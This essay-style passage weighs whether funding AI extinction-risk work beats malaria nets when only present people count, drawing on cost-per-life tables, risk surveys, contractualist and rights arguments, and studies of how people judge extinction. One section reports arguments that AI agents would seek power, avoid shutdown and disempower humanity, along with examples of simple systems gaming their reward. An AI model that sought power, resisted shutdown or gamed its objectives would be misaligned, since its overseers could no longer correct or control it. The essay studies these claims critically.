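In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both studied existential risk, argued that the field depended too much on a "techno-utopian approach" that combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few people hold them, yet these views influence what researchers count as a catastrophe and which remedies they consider. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to welcome other moral views and to give the public a say in decisions about risk.

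Lazar and Nelson applied a similar concern to AI in their *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* They argued that engineers cannot make AI safe by themselves because safety also depends on the institutions and people around a system. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) suggests that the greatest risks from a technology have historically come from the people who control it. Donors who fear permanent disempowerment by a small group already share part of this worry.

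The donors' ranking also differs from the public's. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, most of whom were not experts, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. On average, they rated the impact of both as roughly equal. That is hard to reconcile with the view that extinction is thousands of times worse, though a ten-point scale leaves little room to express such a difference.

Defenders can answer that all private philanthropy has this problem. Crary agrees that other wealthy foundations have it too, since they can decide what counts as good with little public accountability. She adds that tax exemptions deprive the public of money that voters could have directed. If a donor's tax bill falls by 35 cents for each dollar given, a billion dollars of donations costs the public $350 million. Both objections also apply to foundations that share the critics' priorities. DAIR started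 in 2021 with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations, whose boards are also unelected.

Putting the money to a vote might not help the people critics have in mind. American voters would probably spend less on malaria in Africa than Moskovitz and Tuna do, and Africans would have no vote. Private donors can also support causes that governments neglect.

Other donors have the same problem, but that does not excuse AI safety donors, and theirs is worse in some respects. A foundation that pays for a bad museum harms few people, whereas safety donors hope to influence rules and technology that will affect everyone. Control over safety funding is also unusually concentrated. At Humanity AI, ten foundations with separate boards have to work together, and an applicant they reject can still try other large foundations. A safety researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down has far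 fewer other funders to try.

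## Whether AI catastrophe stays a priority when only people alive now count

Price replied to the critics that extinction would kill eight billion living people. Whether that makes AI safety a better use of money than malaria nets depends on how many deaths each prevents per dollar.

### The cost of saving someone alive today

Reducing extinction risk by one basis point prevents 800,000 expected deaths among people alive now. The table applies this number to three prices given earlier: Cotra's cautious figure and the two ends of the range Zhang would consider paying. For comparison, GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000.

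| Price per basis point | Cost per life saved | Compared with GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $25,000 | Five times as expensive |
| $1 billion | $1,250 | A quarter of the cost |
| $100 million | $125 | A fortieth of the cost |

The two causes break even at $4 billion per basis point only if every death counts the same. GiveWell's malaria charities mostly save young children, who can expect perhaps 60 more years, so a year of life costs about $83. Extinction would kill people of every age, who on average have fewer years left. A commenter on Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) points out that if extinction came decades from now, many people alive today would already be dead and the rest would have fewer years to lose.

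The next table shows roughly how much this matters, assuming that the ages of people alive now are spread evenly from 0 to 75 and that everyone would otherwise die at 75.

| When extinction happens | Present people still alive | Years each would lose | Break-even price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 billion | 37.5 | $2.5 billion |
| In 20 years | 5.9 billion | 27.5 | $1.3 billion |
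| In 40 years | 3.7 billion | 17.5 | $540 million |

A donor who counts only present people should therefore pay less than a quarter as much to remove a basis point of risk forty years away as to remove one today, but the adjustment is small for someone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

### What a government should pay

Governments already put a price on saving a citizen's life, and it is far above $5,000. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate what the United States would spend on preventing global disasters if it used its own price.

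That price is the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate it from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, such as the price of a smoke alarm, or from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley rely mostly on Ord for their risk estimates. Over a century, he estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Combining these gives at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in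 the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley count every AI catastrophe in Ord's 10% as one that kills billions, although some would leave people alive under AI rule.

They then make the calculation as unfavourable to spending as they reasonably can:

1. A programme against all three dangers costs $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points.
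3. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so the programme saves about 181,500 of the 330 million Americans in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount of 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life it saves belong to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

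The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. To defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems modest, since it would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is much harder to accept without further evidence.

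Most of the proposed spending would go to pandemic defences rather than AI. Of about $320 billion in total, roughly $300 billion would pay for measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. The pandemic spending may be justified even without considering the risk of global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the annual cost of these measures.

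However, the AI spending can pass a cost-benefit test on its own. On their most cautious figures, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth about $65 billion to the United States, so $10 billion of AI spending would have to reduce it by only about 0.15 basis points to be worthwhile. At Cotra's price, it would reduce the risk by 0.5 basis points.

This does not make the programme a good use of a donor's money. If it prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide for $400 billion, preventing each death costs $80,000, or $16,000 with the larger reduction in risk. Lifland makes the same objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument.

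### What Shulman and Thornley would leave to longtermists

A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would do much more to prevent catastrophes than cost-benefit analysis supports. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never see anyone outside. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept such a policy, and they see moral objections to imposing it.

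They also think it would achieve little extra, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass the ordinary test and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

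This shows why returns fall, but not that they fall fast enough for the ordinary policy to achieve nearly all the possible reduction in risk. If AI safety is very hard, the affordable measures might leave most of the risk in place.

Longtermism would still add some measures, chiefly refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges do almost nothing for most people alive today, but citizens can value things that don't benefit them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to raise the amount people are willing to pay, and to commit to not lobbying for more spending than that amount supports.

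### Do present lives make longtermism unnecessary?

Some people in effective altruism wanted to drop the appeal to future generations because the danger seemed close enough to concern people alive now. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander cited Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 should worry that AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree about what to do.

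Nanda, who had recently joined Anthropic, argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that the main practical conclusions of effective altruism are justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime and engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. In the forum version of the essay, he called himself highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, and said this made basically no difference to what he did.

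A 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, so the problem is certainly large, but the threshold leaves out how much of the risk money can remove. Alexander addresses this by calculating that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He expects that $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk, but Lifland finds this far from obvious. Alexander's example works out at $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction, only three times the top of Zhang's range, and the estimates could easily be off by a factor of three.

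Lifland made his own comparison, counting only people alive now:

| Cause | Lifland's rough cost per life, or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Farm animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| GiveWell's charities | $4,500 |

For AI, he assumes a 10% risk and uses an old guess from 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, which he takes to mean a drop from 10% to 9.9% after 30 years of spending. For pandemics, he starts from a published estimate that gives about $104,000 per life, treats it as very conservative, and chooses a figure a hundred times lower. He regards all five results as roughly equal because any of them could be off by a factor of ten or more. He concludes that AI may well be a good cause for someone who ignores future people, but that putting it far ahead of everything else probably requires caring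 about them.

His essay collects some replies from Twitter. Dustin Moskovitz, the field's biggest donor, wrote that being "merely 4-20X better" without future people did not seem a "slam dunk", and that pandemic work would also bring many other health benefits. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than Lifland's figure implied, so AI work might need to count some benefit to future people to do better than bednets. According to Lifland, Alexander Berger had similar doubts. These remarks date from 2022, but they suggest that at least some of the people behind the largest AI safety budget did not think present lives alone clearly justified it.

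Gregory Lewis had reached a less favorable result four years earlier. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018), he assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over the century, or 0.01% each year, and that spending $1 billion removes 1% of one year's risk. Extinction would deprive 7.6 billion people of an average of 32.5 years each, or about 247 billion years of life. In his simulations, saving one year of life costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

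That is more than 100 times the cost of saving a year of life with malaria nets. The mean probably exaggerates the gap, because averaging costs gives the most weight to simulations in which the money achieves the least. Lewis also reports that the $1 billion would save an expected 330,000 years of life, which works out at about $3,000 per year of life, still 36 times the cost with nets. He thinks this is a good buy compared with extra spending on health care in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best.

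Lewis and Lifland value present lives in nearly the same way. Yet on their central assumptions, saving a life costs about $130,000 in Lewis's model and $375 in Lifland's, a roughly 350-fold difference. A factor of ten comes from their different estimates of the probability of extinction. Nearly all the rest comes from the cost of removing 1% of the century's risk, which is $100 billion in Lewis's model and $3 billion in Lifland's.

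In a reply to Alexander, William MacAskill calls agreement between people with short and long horizons "a very fragile state of affairs". If AI progress slowed for a decade, people who had joined the field because they feared for their own lives might leave it. Others might decide that powerful AI would benefit the present generation enough to justify the risk, and push to develop it faster.

That second possibility matters a great deal when only present people count. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that safe AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if it lowered extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 percentage points. When future people count too, Bostrom's figures imply that even a ten-year pause needs to lower the risk by only a tiny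 fraction of 0.01 percentage points. Someone who counts only present people can therefore support funding safety research and still oppose slowing AI down.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

The best-known estimates of the risk measure different things. Shulman and Thornley cite estimates from a survey of machine learning researchers, from Ord, and from Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on AI systems that seek power. The table also includes a later round of the survey and the forecasts discussed earlier.

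| Who and when | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 and 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5% both times |
| Superforecasters, tournament published in 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
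| Domain experts, same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| People at a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |

Only the tournament's question was limited to extinction. The other figures also cover futures in which people survive without control over their lives, which could be very bad for the present generation without killing anyone. The timing of a catastrophe matters too, because most of today's adults will be dead by 2100 anyway. For both reasons, the chance of AI killing people alive now is lower than the headline figures.

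The estimates also come from different groups of people. Those who attend a summit on existential security are likely to worry about it more than most people do. Machine learning researchers know the technology, but small changes in wording can change their answers. When the same surveys asked about catastrophe caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more likely. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but that may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast to the end of the century.

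### A challenge to the arguments about power

David Thorstad thinks the case for the higher estimates is weaker than it looks. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he examines the argument that Carlsmith made prominent. According to this argument, companies will have strong incentives to build very capable AI agents, and it will be hard to give those agents the right goals. Some agents will then seek power over people, and this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control.

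The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it at all costs. Money would help most people with most of their plans, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument works only if many AI agents want power so much that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

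Supporters point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One was rewarded when it saw no dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but notes that the systems were very simple. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

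Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is often taken to show that most possible goals would lead an agent to avoid being switched off. He argues that counting possible goals doesn't tell us which goals training is likely to produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but it isn't luck when someone with a decent upbringing prefers to help.

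This is a good reason to doubt that power-seeking follows from very general facts about goals. The evidence from GPT-4o is less persuasive, because it shows only that a chatbot from 2024 knew the right answer to a question. The worry is about what a much more capable agent would do during a long task when breaking a rule would help it succeed. Thorstad does not estimate the probability of catastrophe, and he leaves open that better arguments might work. His objections also don't apply to people who use AI to design a virus or seize power. He concludes only that doubts about AI risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. A donor who halves their estimate of the probability of catastrophe should also double their estimate of the cost per life saved by preventing it.

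### Where AI safety beats malaria nets

The next table combines the probability that AI kills everyone within present lifetimes with the share of that risk another $1 billion would remove. A 1% share matches Greaves and MacAskill's guess, and a 0.01% share matches Lewis's model.

Each cell gives the cost per life saved. "Wins" marks costs below about $1,700, at which AI safety beats malaria nets even if the catastrophe is 20 years away and every year of life counts equally. "Loses" marks costs above $5,000. Between those costs, the answer depends on how soon the catastrophe would come and how much weight the donor gives to age.

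| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% | $1 billion removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500, loses | $125,000, loses | $1.25 million, loses |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $3,300, close | $33,000, loses | $330,000, loses |
| 1% (Nanda's threshold) | $1,250, wins | $12,500, loses | $125,000, loses |
| 3% (domain experts) | $420, wins | $4,200, close | $42,000, loses |
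| 10% | $125, wins | $1,250, wins | $12,500, loses |

Nanda's 1% figure is enough in the first column but far too low in the second. For a donor who accepts the superforecasters' estimate, AI safety is at best a close call. A donor who puts the risk at 10% can be ten times less optimistic than Greaves and MacAskill about what money achieves and still prefer AI safety.

Nobody has measured which column is right, and the answer probably changes as spending grows. A commenter on Lifland's essay expects tens of billions of dollars to be spent on reducing existential risk over the next few decades, and guesses that a donation on top of that would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion did. That would move a donor one or two columns to the right. Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026 already exceeds $1 billion, so the first column now looks optimistic for additional money.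 Lifland is less sure that returns fall so steeply, because the field is so immature that its first donors may never have had easy opportunities.

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities estimates that the most cautious projects reduce risk by 0.15 to 0.8 basis points per $1 billion. That comes to between $1,600 and $8,300 per life saved among people alive now, a range that includes the cost of saving a life with bed nets. She considers projects with an expected reduction of more than 50 basis points per $1 billion implausible.

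The table also assumes that the money lowers the risk. If a grant has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of harming, as in the earlier example, every cost is ten times higher. Only two cells then remain below or near the cost of nets: $1,250 for a 10% risk and $4,200 for a 3% risk, both in the first column.

The case for AI safety is stronger if research that prevents extinction also prevents smaller AI disasters, as it may. A commenter on Lewis's essay thinks such side benefits could raise the value of reducing existential risk tenfold. Lewis also mentions that people who avoid extinction might live extremely long and happy lives, in which case people alive today would lose much more if extinction happened.

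### Extinction among other disasters

Counting only people alive now can justify spending to prevent AI catastrophe, at least for donors who think the risk is several per cent and that money still reduces it fairly well. It does not by itself make extinction a higher priority than other disasters that kill huge numbers of people.

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI. But the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is about 5%, and Shulman and Thornley assume that such a war would kill 5 billion people. That makes 250 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million from AI if all of Ord's 10% meant extinction. By that measure, nuclear war is about a third as important as AI instead of a hundredth. With the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI in place of Ord's 10%, nuclear war is eight times as important as AI.

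AI disasters that people survive also matter more when only people alive now count. Participants in the forecasting tournament also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters put it at about 2% and domain experts at 12%. These figures are several times their estimates for extinction, so by their estimates most such disasters would leave survivors.

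Pandemics become a higher priority relative to AI for a similar reason. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in the discussion Lifland collected that the worst engineered virus would probably kill about 99.99% of humanity and leave enough people to recover, whereas AI would kill everyone. He gave this as a reason for longtermists to care more about AI. For someone who counts only people alive now, the two disasters are almost equally bad, because the virus would spare only 800,000 of 8 billion people. That person also has little reason to fund refuges and much more reason to fund vaccines.

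Work on present harms gains the least when only people alive now count. An imaginary $10 million programme protects 50,000 people's savings from fraud. If AI safety costs $1,250 per life saved, the same money would save 8,000 lives, so protecting one person's savings would have to be worth about a sixth of a life for the programme to do as much good. If AI safety costs $25,000 per life, the money would save only 400 people, and a 125th of a life would be enough. Malaria nets would then probably be a better buy than either.

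## Whether extinction stays ahead on other moral views

A donor can reject the total view and still think that the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths it involved. How much priority such a donor should give extinction over other disasters depends on what makes it bad besides the deaths.

### Deaths alone

If only the deaths of people alive now count, extinction is ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, so reducing the probability of extinction by one basis point is worth as much as reducing the probability of the smaller catastrophe by ten. On this view, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is 99% as bad as the war that kills everyone.

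The more likely disaster may then deserve more money. The superforecasters put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity at about 2% and the chance that it causes extinction at 0.38%, which leaves roughly 1.6% for disasters with survivors. If each of these disasters killed a tenth of humanity, they would account for about 13 million expected deaths, compared with 30 million from extinction. The two totals would be about equal if the disasters killed a quarter of humanity on average, or a third using the domain experts' estimates of 12% and 3%.

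The cost of prevention matters too. Suppose $100 million could fund either a 0.01 percentage point reduction in the chance of extinction or a 0.2 percentage point reduction in the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. The pandemic work would prevent 1.6 million expected deaths, twice as many as the extinction work.

### Humanity as something worth keeping

Many people think the number of deaths doesn't fully capture how bad extinction would be. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. But other people will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that is important. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates "equivalence views", on which extinction is only as bad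 as the way it happens, from "further-loss views", on which the end of humanity is a loss in itself. Torres also describes a third group, who think extinction would be good.

Samuel Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* connects the further loss to people who are already alive. He asks readers to imagine they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be appalled, and many would see less point in looking for a cure for cancer or writing a history book, because much of what people do depends on others coming after them. This reason to prevent extinction does not require anyone to value merely possible people. It is strongest when people know the end is coming, though. An AI system that killed everyone in a day would still ruin their projects, but they would not have time to become discouraged.

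The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually come to favour ending the species sooner. On a view like his, extinction is a grave loss for whoever is alive at the time, but the loss doesn't grow with the number of people who might have lived later.

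Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues instead that humanity has "final value", or value for its own sake. On Fanciullo's summary, humanity resembles a natural wonder or a great work of art, and people who properly appreciate its value will be disposed to ensure that it survives. They needn't want as many humans as possible, just as someone who cares about tigers can want the species to continue without wanting a trillion tigers.

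A related argument appeals to past generations. Abolitionists and scientists worked on things they knew they would not live to finish, and extinction would ensure that nobody ever finished them. In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considered whether humanity has a duty to complete its important business, but he came to treat his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Such a duty is hard to define, since some of our ancestors' projects were terrible and others would take only another century or two to finish.

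These arguments give extinction a special importance that near-extinction lacks, because survivors can carry on the species and its projects. None of them includes an estimate of how much worse extinction is, and a budget depends on that estimate. The table adds an extra loss for the end of humanity, measured relative to the deaths of all 8 billion people alive now.

| Extra loss from the end of humanity | Extinction compared with the death of 99% | Extinction compared with the death of a tenth |
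|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 times as bad | 10 times as bad |
| A tenth as bad as everyone's death | 1.1 | 11 |
| As bad as everyone's death | 2 | 20 |
| Ten times as bad | 11 | 110 |
| 25,000 times as bad | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The last row gives the same result as the total view in the earlier example with a hundred trillion future lives. To agree with Parfit that the step from 99% to 100% is the greater one, a person has to believe that extinction involves an extra loss almost as bad as everyone's death. Plenty of people could hold that view, though it is a strong one. Even then, taking more than twenty basis points off the risk of the smaller disaster would be better than taking one off the risk of extinction. It is much harder to believe that the survival of the species is worth 25,000 times as much as the lives of everyone in it, unless one is also counting future people.

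Frick's idea is ambiguous about permanent disempowerment. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that he leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in. A population that AI systems keep fed but powerless has survived as a species, but it may have lost most of what was worth preserving if survival means that people go on directing their own history. Owen Clifton considers something like this second meaning in the abstract of a 2025 article. A dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, he observes, yet losing the utopia seems terrible and losing the dystopia does not. He therefore asks whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad. If it can, a takeover that left people with nothing to decide might be nearly as bad as extinction.

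### Contractualism and small chances

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them. Their objections must be compared one at a time, so no number of headaches can outweigh one death.

Finneron-Burns applies this to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons it might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. It seems to follow that if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered for it, human extinction would wrong no one. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), object to the assumption she and Frick make about merely possible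 people. If possible people had even weak claims to exist, extinction would be worse than she allows, but a contractualist still couldn't add those claims up.

Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different difficulty, which remains even if future people have the same claims as anyone else. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can fund either treatment for ten dying patients or research into AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives and the treatment ten.

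Curran thinks a contractualist should treat the patients, because each patient goes from certain death to almost certain survival, while each citizen gains one chance in two million. Some philosophers relax contractualism by letting people add up complaints that are strong enough to be "relevant" to the strongest one. To test whether the citizens' complaints are relevant, Curran describes a man who sees a child choking across a fairly dangerous road. He would be wrong to stay put just to avoid a tiny risk of being hit. She argues that if he can't put his tiny risk ahead of the child's life, the citizens can't put theirs ahead of the patients' lives.

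Arthur might answer that he cares about whoever would actually die, and that 50 deaths are worse than ten. This answer would work if each citizen faced a separate risk, since about 50 of them would die without the research. But in an AI catastrophe either all 100 million die or none do. No outcome contains 50 deaths, and he is almost certain that choosing the research will save nobody.

The same reasoning rules out some sensible policies. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a city of ten million people under a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead cure one man, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet contractualism seems to favour curing Donald. Curran admits that this is "a hard bullet" to bite.

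One of her replies is that a government should judge whole programmes. A single project of this kind will probably save nobody, but 10,000 independent ones would be 99% likely to prevent at least one disaster. This reply doesn't explain why a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worth having, even though the complaints of the people it might save count for less than Donald's. It would also justify useless projects that belong to a successful programme. Her other reply is that people know how to limit the damage from many natural disasters, whereas we don't know whether anything we do for the far future will work. An evacuation plan works when the volcano erupts, and over a long enough period it probably will erupt.

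Curran's distinction would favour much work on recoverable disasters over work on extinction. Better detection of new viruses is very likely to save somebody's life within a few decades, because outbreaks keep happening, but nobody can claim the same likelihood for research on controlling a superintelligent system.

Her argument is less damaging to AI safety when the people at risk are alive now and the programme is large. If the risk of extinction is 10% and $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, each of 8 billion people gains one chance in 1,000 of avoiding death. If a mosquito net costs $5 and it takes $5,000 to save a life, a net gives its owner the same chance. A contractualist who compares people's prospects could treat the two groups' complaints as equally strong and favour AI safety because it helps more people. A contractualist who compares outcomes would still choose nets, since $1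 billion of them will almost certainly save many people, while the AI programme has a 99.9% chance of saving no one from extinction. If the risk of extinction is only 0.1%, each person's gain falls to one chance in 100,000, and AI safety looks weak on both views.

### Rights and self-government

On many rights-based views, causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Critics of extinction funding could therefore argue that present harms come first, because a company that sells faulty face-recognition software takes part in a wrongful arrest, whereas people might only fail to stop a future catastrophe.

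The argument applies better to companies than to donors, because a donor who funds neither fraud prevention nor AI safety fails to prevent both harms but causes neither. The duty not to cause harm also covers extinction when people build the machine that causes it. A company that knowingly exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death without their consent may violate their rights even if nobody dies. Rights theorists struggle to say how large a risk must be to count as a violation, since driving also puts strangers at risk, but 1% is far above any risk people accept from their neighbours.

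Donors whose money comes from AI companies face a harder choice. If their company's products have helped criminals empty people's bank accounts, the founders may owe those victims something that a bystander does not. They may also have a special duty to reduce the extinction risk their own systems create. A rights-based view therefore gives them reasons to spend on both the victims and extinction risk, and compensation for a proven injury normally comes before charity.

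On these views, permanent disempowerment wrongs living people even if nobody dies. People in a colony whose rulers keep them healthy and comfortable can still object that they don't govern themselves, without showing that freedom would make them happier. The non-identity problem doesn't defeat this objection, because a child born into slavery has a right to be free even if she would never have existed without slavery. Later generations under an AI regime could therefore claim that it wrongs them, whereas people who never exist because of extinction have no rights to violate. If rights violations add up across people, a regime that lasted for thousands of years could be worse than extinction.

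### How people judge Parfit's comparison

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the two wars. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first step down or the second was worse. Choosing the second counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

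Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as better than today in every way, with no war, crime or depression. The table gives the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

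| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The researchers replicated the study themselves with American and Oxford samples, and most of the pattern held, except that the increase in the sterility version fell just short of statistical significance in the American sample. No other team appears to have published a replication.

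Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and overlook the long-run consequences. The results fit that explanation, but the wording allows others. The version without a prompt does not mention recovery, so someone who expected the 80% catastrophe to permanently ruin civilisation could choose the first step for a longtermist reason. The reminder also steers participants towards a particular answer, but half of the British group didn't give it. If the harm of each death adds up and humanity fully recovers from the 80% catastrophe, a person should choose the second step only if the end of humanity is at least 60% as bad as the death of everyone alive. People can care a great deal about humanity's survival and still think its end less bad than that.

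The 71 people in the last column were mostly effective altruists, and many had probably seen Parfit's example before. Their answers show that people who give priority to existential risk tend to share his judgment, but not whether the judgment led them to that priority or resulted from it.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys in which about two thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants considered extinction within a century bad. Most of the rest considered it neither good nor bad. The Americans' strongest reasons included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which seem closer to Frick's and Scheffler's views than to a concern for total wellbeing. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to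 reach 30% before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority. For Chinese participants, the figures were 15% and 40%.

Spending 10 to 15 minutes teaching Americans to reason in expected value did not make them rank extinction any higher. In another experiment, people first considered a risk to a city of one million. Afterwards they said that a 9.5% chance of extinction, instead of 20%, would make it the top priority, but they gave it no more weight against healthcare or education. Coleman and colleagues did not compare extinction with recoverable disasters, so the studies cannot show whether most people would fund pandemic defences before work on AI takeover.

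Surveys like these can't settle whether Parfit was right, since either the majority or the minority could be wrong, but they are evidence against calling the donors' ranking common sense. They also bear on how much a government that follows its citizens' values may spend on humanity's survival. However, the answers depend heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind homelessness and law and order.
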